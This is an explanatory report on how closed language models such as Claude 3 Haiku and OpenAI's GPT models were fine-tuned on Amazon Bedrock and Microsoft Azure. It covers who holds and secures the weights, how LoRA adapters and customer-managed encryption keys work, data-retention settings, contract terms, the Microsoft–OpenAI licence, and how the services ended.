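# Fine-tuning closed AI models on Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds: who holds the weights and who protects them

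## How a closed model can be fine-tuned on someone else's servers

Cloud fine-tuning lets a business train a closed commercial language model further on its own examples without receiving the model. Three developers have offered it through large cloud platforms. Anthropic offered it for a Claude model on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from several companies. OpenAI offered it for GPT models on Microsoft's Azure, and Google for Gemini models on Vertex AI, the machine-learning platform of its own cloud. As of December 2026, much of this fine-tuning has ended or is being phased out.

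A training job needs a working copy of the model it trains, so if the job runs on the cloud company's machines, the copy has to be there too. Anthropic and OpenAI don't let anyone download these models, yet a copy sits in another company's data centre. This raises the questions of who holds that copy, who is responsible for keeping it secure, and how much each party takes on trust.

### Weights, closed models and theft

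A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time until the model predicts text well. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the storage needed for the leading models of its day in the terabytes. Weights are stored as files, so anyone with access can copy them, but a company can also keep them in one well-guarded place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights in this respect with research know-how, which leaks through code, documents and conversation. A developer that places its weights with a cloud partner gives up some of the advantage of keeping them in one place, since there are more machines to secure and more people who work on them.

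A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not publish. Customers send it text and get text back. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download freely. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), there are many degrees of access between the two, but publishing the weights is the critical boundary, because afterwards the developer can neither withdraw the model nor see what people do with it. The developer of a closed model can do both. Anthropic, for example, banned accounts that had misused Claude and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A closed model can still run on another company's computers, because "closed" describes only who can download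 the weights.

Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it on outside machines, free of all monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic gives this as its reason for guarding weights in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the security measures for its model Claude Opus 4. RAND found that the thief would need only two other things, computing power and the model's architecture. It estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. By contrast, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A competitor could also sell the stolen model as a service or fine-tune it further at negligible marginal cost, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of graphics chips.

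RAND counted at least one permanent leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about a year, so a stolen closed model loses value as it ages and may eventually offer little that a free download would not.

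### What a fine-tuning job does

The customer starts with a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the customer wants. A bank that wants to sort its incoming messages might pair "I was charged twice" with the label "billing". The training program turns the prompt into numbers and multiplies them by one grid of weights (a matrix) after another to produce a probability for every possible next token. It then computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the model was, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If the model gives "billing" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. For an answer of several tokens, the program adds up the losses.

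Next comes the gradient. The program works back through the same matrices from the last to the first and calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Then it makes the update, moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. If the probability of "billing" rises to 0.5 after some updates, the loss on that example falls to 0.69. The program repeats the cycle over all the examples, often several times, to produce the tuned model.

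Both directions of this calculation use the weights as ordinary numbers, so encrypted weights must be decrypted before a processor can use them. Sending prompts to the developer and getting answers back is not enough, because the answers do not contain the gradient. Either the examples must be sent to where the weights are, or the weights must be sent to where the job will run. A developer that lets a cloud company run the job has chosen the second option. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's operator, can change who can read the weights there, but the processor still needs them.

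### Changing all the weights, or adding an adapter

The cycle above describes full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. It produces a second model as large as the first. Training also needs a lot of memory, because the usual method keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square for each weight it trains. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that full fine-tuning of GPT-3 takes 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory, and that each customised version takes 350 gigabytes of storage.

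Their alternative, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, an adapter. (All eight researchers were at Microsoft, as it happens.) Take one weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning would replace it with W plus some change of the same size. Low-rank adaptation forces that change to be the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

tuned matrix = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67,108,864 parameters. With a rank of 16, which is the width of the thin matrices, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the parameter count of such an adapter as the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. Here that is 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 parameters, or about 0.4% of the number in W.

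At the start of training, B contains only zeros, so BA is also zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. The program then updates only B and A, leaving W unchanged. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task needs only a low-rank change, and their test results were consistent with this. On GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, full fine-tuning of RoBERTa large, a 355-million-parameter model, scored 88.9 on average, while an adapter with 0.8 million trained parameters scored 89.0. They acknowledged that hard tasks would require more trained parameters.

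Training or running an adapter still requires the base weights, the developer's original numbers. For an input x, the tuned layer computes Wx + BAx, where W is the layer's base weights and BA is the adapter, so every prediction uses W. Computing the gradient also requires base weights, because the calculation has to pass back through the frozen matrices of later layers to reach an adapter in an earlier one. Adapters reduce the memory that training needs beyond the base model. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is the size of the base model itself.

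Adapters are attractive for a cloud service because they save storage. In one set-up, the GPT-3 adapter took 35 megabytes. A hundred customised models would then need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Many customers can share one copy of the base model, and the host swaps in the right adapter for each request. Google's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023), a white paper on its own cloud, describes this design. The shared service loads the frozen weights when it starts, receives a customer's adapter for the duration of a request, and returns the answer without modifying the model. Training is less efficient because Google loads the frozen weights and the customer's examples onto machines in a tenant project, which it runs separately for each customer project.

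Adapters also change what a thief gets. Anyone who copies a fully fine-tuned model can run it, but an adapter can't run without the base model. However, a host may add BA into W ahead of time to speed up responses, which again produces a full-size model. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers W, which they present as a convenient way to switch between tasks. It also means that a merged model needs the same protection as the base.

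Fine-tuning also creates a risk for the developer even if nobody steals the weights. Anthropic expects fine-tuning to make safeguards easy to bypass or remove, and warns that a model might not pass its safety tests if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation. The developer therefore has reason to care about what customers train the model on, as well as the security of its weights.

### Three parties, and a division of duties made for two

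The developer made the model, the cloud host owns the machines that run the fine-tuning job, and the customer supplies the training examples and pays. On Bedrock and Azure these are three separate companies, but on Vertex AI, Google is both developer and host.

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under a standard arrangement called the shared responsibility model. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, from the buildings up to the software that splits one physical machine into many virtual ones. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, and how much work that involves depends on the product. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine has to patch its operating system, while one that uses a finished storage service mainly has to manage its data, encryption options and access permissions. Microsoft's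 *Describe the shared responsibility model* is similar. Microsoft does more when the service is more complete, but the customer is always responsible for its data, user accounts, devices and settings.

AWS and Microsoft have both extended the shared responsibility model to AI without adding a third party. AWS's *Data protection* applies it to Bedrock. AWS protects the infrastructure, and the customer keeps control of their content. Microsoft divides an AI product into a platform, an application and its usage. It says that weights need safeguarding in the platform layer, but gives no separate role to an outside company that owns them. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes the handling of AI risks as shared "between Microsoft and customers", including when a customer builds a custom deployment on Azure OpenAI.

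The sensible reading of the shared responsibility model is that Anthropic's weights on Amazon's cloud, and OpenAI's on Microsoft's, are part of the service, which would make the host responsible for them. They are certainly not the customer's content. But the shared responsibility model sets out what a host and its customer owe each other, and losing the weights would hurt the developer first. Anything the host owes the developer has to come from a separate agreement to which the customer is not a party.

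The US senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to ask how each guards against Chinese espionage and secures sensitive model information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The letters do not necessarily show that the senators regard cloud hosts as custodians of other companies' weights, because Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models.

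### What a customer's own key protects

Encryption is one of the customer's tasks, and cloud companies sell customer-managed keys for it. The host stores a file in encrypted form, and its software needs the customer's key to open it. The customer decides which services may use the key and can withdraw that permission, which makes the stored file unreadable even though it remains on the host's disks. This is useful for a customer that wants to be sure an old tuned model is gone.

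Google said in its 2023 white paper that such a key would cover the training data in storage and the stored adapters, with support planned for the product's general release. Both are data at rest. During training, the machine has to decrypt the examples to compute a loss, and it holds the adapter in readable form while updating it. The key controls whether that decryption happens but not who can look at the memory afterwards, and withdrawing the key later does not erase copies already made.

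The customer's key also does not cover the base weights, which belong to the developer. In a shared service, many customers depend on the same copy of those weights, so a customer whose key locked that copy could shut down the model for everyone else. A customer can therefore hold the key to its tuned model but have no control over the base weights, which are far larger and which the tuned model needs to run.

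### Five questions for each service

The three services use different technology and contracts, and their makers describe them in different terms. Asking the same five questions about each service makes them comparable.

1. Where are the base weights? A usable copy has to be wherever the job runs, but there may be others, in several regions or with several companies.

2. Who can reach them? Ownership does not settle this. On Bedrock, AWS runs the Model Deployment Accounts that hold each developer's model, and by its account the developers have no access to them.

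3. Who can read the training data? The examples may include medical notes or customer complaints. The host's staff and the developer are the obvious candidates, and so are other customers if the separation between them fails.

4. Who holds the tuned model, and who can delete it? The customer paid for it and may be the only one allowed to use it, while the file itself stays on the host's machines.

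5. Who can end the service? An adapter fits only the base model on which the job trained it. If the developer or the host retires that base, the tuned model stops working too, even for a customer that has kept every file and every key.

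## Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock

Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest and fastest model in Anthropic's Claude 3 family, was the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune on Bedrock. From November 2024 to March 2026, they could train it further on their own examples without applying for access. The service ran only in AWS's Oregon data centres, on a copy of the model in an account that AWS runs and Anthropic cannot enter.

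### From consulting project to self-service

At its re:Invent conference in November 2023, AWS (2023) announced that Bedrock customers could fine-tune models from Cohere, Meta and Amazon. It described fine-tuning for Claude as "coming soon".

AWS first offered fine-tuning of Claude as a kind of consulting project. From early 2024, it invited customers to work with its Generative AI Innovation Center, whose researchers would help set the goals, choose the tests and fine-tune Claude on the customer's data, in collaboration with Anthropic's science team. The customer would then use the finished model privately through Bedrock. AWS staff were therefore meant to handle customers' data, and AWS did not say whether Anthropic's scientists would see it too. AWS's later statements that model developers have no access to training data apply to the automated service and may not hold for these early projects.

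The automated service went into preview on 10 July 2024. Customers had to ask their AWS account team for access or file a support ticket, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)*. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes a test in which the company fine-tuned Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%, and tokens per query fell by 85%, presumably because a tuned model needs fewer instructions in each prompt. SK Telecom, an early customer, reported a 73% increase in positive feedback on its support agents' responses. These figures come from a launch announcement, so they illustrate what the service was for but are weaker evidence of how well it worked in general.

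Anthropic also said that its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs, but it did not describe the technique. This claim is in some tension with its later warning that fine-tuning could make safeguards easy to bypass. Both could be true if someone screened the training examples, or if the risk was small for a model as limited as Haiku.

Fine-tuning became generally available on 1 November 2024 in the US West (Oregon) Region (us-west-2), a geographical group of AWS data centres. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*, a training file could hold between 32 and 10,000 examples, each shorter than 32,000 tokens. AWS described Bedrock as the only fully managed service where customers could fine-tune Claude.

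### The Model Deployment Account

In Amazon's cloud, machines, files and permissions belong to an AWS account, and other accounts need permission to reach them. Bedrock uses separate accounts to keep model developers' models apart. Each developer has one Model Deployment Account in each Region, so Anthropic's models in Oregon share an account with each other but not with Meta's.

The Bedrock team at AWS owns and operates these accounts. After Anthropic delivers a model to AWS, Bedrock puts what AWS calls a "deep copy" of Anthropic's inference and training software into the accounts. In programming, a deep copy duplicates an object and everything it refers to, so the copy doesn't depend on the original. Anthropic has no access to the accounts afterwards, so AWS says Anthropic can't see customers' prompts, Claude's answers or Bedrock's logs.

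AWS mentions the software here but not the weights, which the software needs to produce an answer. AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), a blog post summarising a talk at an AWS security conference, says the base model is stored in a bucket in the separate account.

The arrangement protects customers from Anthropic but does little to protect Anthropic from AWS. Anthropic gives AWS its weights and training program, but can't access the accounts to see what happens to them. Unless a private agreement gives Anthropic some right to inspect the accounts, it depends on AWS to report any problem.

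Haiku was on AWS's machines regardless of fine-tuning, because Bedrock also sold ordinary access to the model. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists it in 17 Regions, but some of those may have passed requests to machines elsewhere, so there may have been fewer than 17 copies. Only Oregon took fine-tuning jobs. Fine-tuning there added a program that used customers' files to change or extend Claude's weights, and a growing collection of tuned models for AWS to store.

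### One job from start to finish

Suppose the bank from the earlier example wants to fine-tune Haiku to sort its incoming messages. The best description of such a fine-tuning job is *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock*, a January 2025 post on AWS's machine learning blog. The post uses one of Meta's Llama models as its example, but the same workflow applies to Bedrock fine-tuning in general.

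The bank first puts its examples in a storage bucket in its own AWS account. It then creates a role, a set of permissions that someone else can take on temporarily. The role grants permission to read the examples and write results to a second bucket. A trust policy attached to the role allows the Bedrock service to take it on.

Bedrock uses roles from many customers, and one customer might try to trick it into using another customer's role. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. AWS's *Model customization access and security* suggests that the customer put its account number in the role's trust policy, so that Bedrock can use the role only for that customer's jobs. The customer can also restrict the role to particular jobs.

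Next, the bank submits the job. It chooses the base model, gives the location of the examples, and sets training options such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. It can also name an encryption key. Bedrock then starts the training in the Model Deployment Account for Anthropic's models. According to AWS Community, the training runs on SageMaker, AWS's general machine-learning service, and a separate Bedrock account directs it.

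The job now has the weights, but the examples are still in the bank's account. It requests temporary credentials under the bank's role from AWS's Security Token Service. If the bank has set up a private network inside AWS, Bedrock places a network interface (a virtual network card) in it. The job fetches the examples through that interface, and a private connection to the storage service keeps the traffic off the public internet. The bank can set firewall rules for the interface, and Bedrock labels it with the job's identifier so the bank can tell what it is for. AWS recommends the private network but does not require it.

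The job only reads the training data, but it must also write its results to the second bucket. AWS Community therefore overstates the limit when it describes the job's access to the customer's account as read-only. If the bank uses a private network, Bedrock also needs permission to create the interface.

Training can take several hours, depending on the size of the data and the settings, according to AWS's *Submit a model customization job for fine-tuning*. During that time, the examples and the weights are on the same AWS machines.

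When the job finishes, Bedrock keeps the tuned model and never gives the bank its weights. It sends the bank a table of training metrics and, for some jobs, a second table with results on a validation set, which consists of examples the model did not train on. AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job* describes the columns, which include the loss at each step and the perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss per token). A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The bank can use these numbers to tell whether training helped.

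At launch, the bank had to buy Provisioned Throughput to use its tuned model. AWS reserves this capacity for one customer and sets the price by the amount and the length of the commitment. By 2026, AWS also described on-demand deployments for customised models.

### What the customer's key controls

By default, Bedrock encrypts tuned models with keys that AWS owns. Customers can't view these keys, manage them or audit their use, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. A customer that wants this control has to supply a customer-managed key from AWS's Key Management Service (KMS).

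Bedrock encrypts the tuned model's files itself, using a data key it requests from KMS. KMS returns the key in two forms, a readable one that Bedrock uses to encrypt the files and a copy that KMS has encrypted under the customer's key. To open the files later, Bedrock sends the encrypted copy back to KMS, which decrypts it if Bedrock still has permission.

That permission is called a grant. When the bank names its key in a fine-tuning job, Bedrock creates a primary grant, which lets Bedrock check the key, generate data keys, decrypt them, and issue further grants. The primary grant stays active as long as the tuned model is in use. If the bank deletes the tuned model, the grant retires automatically.

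Bedrock issues secondary grants for individual tasks, such as running the training job, copying a tuned model or setting up Provisioned Throughput, and each grant ends when its task does. A secondary grant allows checking the key, generating data keys and decrypting them, but not creating more grants.

If the bank revokes the primary grant, or changes its key policy to deny Bedrock access, Bedrock can no longer decrypt the stored tuned model. A policy change may take a short while to spread through KMS. Revoking a secondary grant would presumably interrupt only one task, since the primary grant would still let Bedrock issue another secondary grant.

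AWS does not say whether revoking a grant also stops a tuned model that is already running on reserved machines, so a cautious customer would also delete the Provisioned Throughput.

The key also controls access within the bank. Bedrock stores a small piece of encrypted text next to the tuned model and uses it to check whether the person calling the model has permission to use the key. An employee who is allowed to use Bedrock but not the key can't use the tuned model. The bank can log Bedrock's requests to KMS. Those logs record when Bedrock used the key, but not what software or people did with the decrypted model afterwards.

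### Where the tuned model is, and what it is

AWS has described the location of tuned models in several ways that do not obviously agree. In the January 2025 post, AWS said Bedrock stores the finished files in the "model provider AWS account". Read literally, that would be Anthropic's account. AWS's page on job results calls the location "AWS managed storage scoped to your AWS account". According to AWS Community, the tuned model is in a dedicated bucket in the Model Deployment Account.

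The phrase "model provider AWS account" in the 2025 post is most likely loose wording for the account that AWS runs for that provider's models. Taken literally, as an account that Anthropic controlled, it would contradict the rest of the post. Tuned models can repeat parts of their training examples, as AWS warns, so keeping them in such an account would give Anthropic a way to get customers' data. Yet AWS said in the same post that model developers have no access to that data, and earlier in its description of the workflow it placed the training job in the "model deployment accounts".

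"Scoped to your AWS account" then describes who may use the tuned model, not where it is stored. On this reading, the files are in AWS's storage, in the same account as the base model, and only the bank can send prompts to the tuned model.

AWS did not say, in announcing either the preview or the general release, whether the fine-tuned model was a full set of weights or an adapter. Both times, it said that Bedrock makes a "separate copy" of the base model for each customer and trains that copy. This sounds like full fine-tuning, and the AWS announcement of November 2024 also includes a general definition of fine-tuning as updating the weights. But Bedrock could also keep the private copy frozen and train an adapter on top of it.

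The way AWS sold the service doesn't show whether a tuned Haiku was a full copy of the model or used an adapter. Reserved capacity suits a full copy, but it is also a convenient way to charge for any customised model. On-demand deployments are easier to offer with adapters, but AWS described them for customised models in general and didn't say how a tuned Haiku worked.

Whether every job produces a full copy of the weights would matter more to Anthropic than to the bank. If every job did, each tuned model in Oregon would be another complete set of Claude weights that could be stolen. Customer-managed keys would also matter more, because some of the stored weights would be encrypted under keys that neither AWS nor Anthropic chose.

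AWS's promise that each copy is "accessible only by you" needs careful reading, because although the customer can send the model prompts and delete it, AWS's systems store it, decrypt it and load it onto machines.

### Who can read the examples and the prompts

A fine-tuning job downloads the contents of the customer's training file to machines in an account that the Bedrock team runs, while the original file stays in the customer's bucket. In 2024, Anthropic told customers that their training data remains within their AWS environment, which is true only if that environment includes Bedrock.

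AWS says that Bedrock uses training and validation data only for fine-tuning, does not keep it after the job, and does not share it with third parties. The tuned model can still retain the data. AWS advises customers who have trained on confidential text by mistake to delete the tuned model, filter the examples and train again.

AWS went further in January 2025 and said that customers' data is also "unavailable to the Amazon Bedrock service team". That team operates the accounts in which the jobs run, and its software has to read the training examples, so the claim can only be about people. Engineers can run a service without being able to open the files it processes, but AWS did not explain in the post what would stop them from doing so.

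More recently, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* has described Bedrock as having "zero operator access", with exceptions for detecting abuse and child sexual abuse material. For some newer models, those exceptions allow for human review. Anthropic makes human review of prompts and answers a condition of using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and AWS does the reviewing.

Customers control this through a setting that AWS's *Data retention* describes. Its modes run from the strictest to the most permissive:

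- **none:** Bedrock writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage and shares nothing with the developer.
- **default:** the model's own policy applies. AWS may keep data to detect abuse, but the developer does not receive it.
- **aws_review:** AWS may keep prompts and answers and have people read them, if the model's developer requires it.
- **provider_data_share:** an older mode that gives permission to share data with the developer. Bedrock does not currently use that permission, and treats the mode like aws_review.

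A customer can set a mode for a single project or for its whole account in a Region. If it does neither, the model's default applies. If a customer has set the mode to "none" and calls Fable 5, Bedrock returns an error rather than overriding the setting. A model that permits "none", such as Claude Opus 4.8, retains nothing whichever mode the customer has chosen, including "aws_review".

For the two Fable models, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days in the Region that processed the request, which can differ from the one the customer called. Customers can ask for an exemption, and Anthropic decides who is eligible.

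None of this applied to tuned versions of Haiku, because the modes cover prompts and answers rather than training examples, and AWS says nothing changed for Claude models older than Fable 5. The modes still show how the three parties can divide a task. Anthropic sets the condition, the customer has to accept it, and AWS's staff read text that Anthropic never receives.

### Two contracts

A Bedrock customer who uses Claude has contracts with both AWS and Anthropic. Anthropic, not AWS, sells the model, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's terms of August 2025. An earlier version of those terms had customers acknowledge that Anthropic was not responsible for Bedrock, which AWS hosts and manages.

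Anthropic promises in the 2025 terms not to train models on customer content. Its *Service Specific Terms* apply this promise to fine-tuning by treating a customer's training examples as customer content. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to train competing models, so these terms also make an exception for fine-tuning done solely for the customer's own use of the fine-tuning service.

Ownership of the tuned model is less clear. Anthropic assigns the customer its rights in "outputs", but defines those as responses to what the customer submits, which would not normally include a set of weights. The fine-tuning clause defines a "Fine-Tuned Model" without specifying who owns it. Under the general intellectual property clause, neither side gains rights in the other's property unless the terms expressly grant them. The terms most naturally mean that the bank owns its examples and may use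 the tuned model through the service, but does not own the Claude weights inside it.

The terms limit both Anthropic's and the customer's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. They also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. If the bank had paid Anthropic $20,000 over the year and a leak of its tuned model cost it $2 million, it could recover at most $20,000 from Anthropic, assuming the limit was enforceable. It would also have to show that Anthropic was at fault, which would be difficult if the leak came from an account that only AWS could enter.

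Indemnities, in which one side agrees to defend the other against claims by outsiders, are an exception. Anthropic will defend a customer against claims that the customer's paid use of Claude infringes intellectual property. Fine-tuning weakens that protection, because Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's modifications or from data the customer supplied. If a tuned model reproduced a copyrighted article from the bank's examples, the bank would probably have to defend itself, and might have to defend Anthropic too.

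In its Service Terms of May 2026, AWS provides previews "as is" and advises against using them for sensitive data unless it has told customers otherwise. It limits its total liability to what the customer paid for the preview in the twelve months before the claim. It may delete the customer's content when the preview ends, and does not promise to move that content to the finished product. If similar terms applied in 2024, a company that tuned Haiku during the preview had no assurance that its tuned model would still be available in November.

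### The end of the service

On 10 March 2026, Claude 3 Haiku became what AWS calls a Legacy model in Oregon and most of the other Regions that offered it. AWS says that the developer decides when this happens and that AWS notifies customers. From that day, customers could no longer start new fine-tuning jobs on Haiku or buy new Provisioned Throughput for it.

Customers who already had a tuned model could keep using the capacity they had bought, or set up an on-demand deployment. AWS warned that they might lose access if they left the model unused for 15 days. From 10 June, they could also expect higher prices, set by the developer. Haiku reached end of life on 10 September 2026, and requests to it in Oregon began to fail. A customer that finished fine-tuning in the week before the March deadline had about six months to use the tuned model.

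Haiku lasted longer in six other Regions, with end-of-life (EOL) dates of 13 or 27 November 2026. AWS says that a model spends at least six months in Legacy status before EOL, but in those six Regions it scheduled 31 to 43 days and didn't explain the difference. The extra weeks probably didn't help owners of tuned models much, because their fine-tuning jobs had all run in Oregon. Bedrock can copy customised models to other Regions, but AWS's general instructions for doing so don't establish that a tuned Haiku could be copied.

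AWS does not say whether it deletes customers' tuned models at end of life. It urges customers to move customised deployments to a newer model beforehand, which in practice means training again. The bank still has its examples and tables of metrics, and it could use the examples to tune one of Amazon's Nova models. It can also revoke its key to ensure that Bedrock can't open any remaining files.

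It is also unclear what happens to the base weights. AWS says it has removed retired models from the Regions it lists, which could mean that it has deleted the weights or only that it no longer offers the model. AWS also allows for a customer to keep access after EOL through a private arrangement with the developer, which Anthropic would have to agree to. Any such arrangement would need a working copy of the model somewhere.

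No newer Claude replaced Haiku. At the end of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Haiku as the only Claude among 15 models. The list was out of date, because Haiku had been closed to new jobs since March and four of the listed Meta Llama models had reached end of life in Oregon on 7 July. But it also included Amazon's second-generation Nova 2 Lite, so AWS had been adding new models even if it was slow to remove old ones. The lack of a later Claude on the list is therefore better evidence of what AWS offered than Haiku's inclusion.

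When Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic in late 2024, it announced that AWS customers would get early access to fine-tuning on new Claude models, with a period for each model in which nobody else could offer it. But as far as AWS's public documentation shows, no Claude model has been open to new fine-tuning jobs on Bedrock since 10 March 2026. Anthropic's terms still provide for fine-tuning services, so Anthropic could be fine-tuning models privately for selected customers, as AWS did at the start of 2024.

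### The five questions for Bedrock

The answers below are for Claude 3 Haiku while customers could still fine-tune it or use their tuned models.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where are the base weights? | In Model Deployment Accounts on AWS's machines. Fine-tuning jobs used the one in Oregon. AWS offered Haiku in 17 Regions, so there were probably other copies. |
| Who can reach them? | AWS's Bedrock systems. Anthropic has no access to the accounts, and customers can only send prompts. |
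| Who can read the training data? | The customer, and AWS's training software during the job. AWS says that neither Anthropic nor the Bedrock team can. |
| Who holds the tuned model, and who can delete it? | AWS stores it. The customer can delete it, or block access to the stored files if it chose its own key, but can't download it. AWS does not say whether it is an adapter or a full set of weights. |
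| Who can end the service? | Anthropic decides when a model becomes Legacy, and AWS then closes it to new jobs and later stops serving it. Customers can continue after EOL only by private arrangement with Anthropic. |

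## OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud under a licence that covers the weights. Microsoft sells GPT to Azure customers itself, unlike Amazon, whose Bedrock customers buy Claude from Anthropic. Azure customers buy GPT through Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry), the part of Azure where they choose, fine-tune and deploy models.

OpenAI also sells its models directly, and for years it ran its own fine-tuning service, separate from Microsoft's. According to Microsoft, the OpenAI models on Foundry do not interact with anything OpenAI operates, including ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, the interface other companies' software uses to call its models. MSDynamicsWorld reports similar assurances from a Microsoft vice-president. A business that wanted a tuned GPT model could go to either company, and the choice between them became important in 2026.

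### The licence and its revisions

Microsoft made three agreements with OpenAI, in 2019, 2021 and 2023, each combining an investment with rights to technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described them in court in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that Microsoft gave OpenAI $13 billion, custom-built supercomputers and cloud computing. In return it got OpenAI's know-how, a financial return and an "exclusive" licence to turn the technology into products. The licence excluded only other companies, because OpenAI kept the right to sell its technology too.

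Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and will later be entitled to one for every ten people OpenAI employs. Engineers who have worked alongside a model's makers can know how to train and serve it, which can't be learned from the weights alone. Nadella maintained that Microsoft had acquired rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company, according to Waters (2026), in *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*. Musk's lawyers disputed this, but Microsoft can hold a copy of OpenAI's weights without controlling the company.

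The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to anything OpenAI developed after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The two companies announced new terms in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, end earlier.

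In the same announcements, the companies said that research does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code, fine-tuning code or anything related to data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. This is the clearest public evidence that Microsoft's licence covers both the weights and the code for fine-tuning them.

The wording is awkward, though, and Lockwood, who summarised the terms as an outside reader, found the division between research and everything else unclear. One source of confusion is that the companies count models meant only for internal use as research, but do not count weights as research. The most natural reading is that Microsoft has rights through 2032 to the weights of models that OpenAI sells, and rights that end sooner to the models that OpenAI keeps for itself.

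When OpenAI announced new funding and partners in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement published by Microsoft that their October terms still stood. They amended those terms two months later, and Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence was no longer exclusive.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
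| Exclusive? | Yes, until AGI | No |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API on Azure only, except to US national security customers. Other products on any cloud. | Everything on any cloud, but on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support it |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until a panel of experts verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | Not in the announcement. OpenAI separately said it was winding down transfers. |

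The last entry comes from a Financial Times report, republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). OpenAI said it would stop transferring frontier research to Microsoft except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. Microsoft can't sell a model on Azure without the model's weights, so this exception must cover them. The report also says the companies dropped the clause that could have ended Microsoft's access once AGI was achieved. It says Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence "after 2032", but both companies' own statements give a different date, which is safer to rely on.

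Since April 2026, OpenAI has been free to place its weights with more cloud hosts. Azure may not have been the only outside host even before then, because OpenAI agreed in the summer of 2025 to use Google's cloud to run its services (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

### What is published and what is inferred

The announcements are short lists of points rather than the contract itself. Microsoft says it hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, and both companies say Microsoft has rights to the weights and the fine-tuning code. Microsoft therefore almost certainly holds working copies of the weights. Foundry's tuning jobs probably also use code that came from OpenAI, though neither company has published this.

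Microsoft might also be able to keep fine-tuning OpenAI's models after OpenAI stopped doing so, because the licence seems to give it everything it would need. But the contract may contain conditions that neither company has mentioned, and the right to use fine-tuning code doesn't necessarily include the right to offer fine-tuning of every model.

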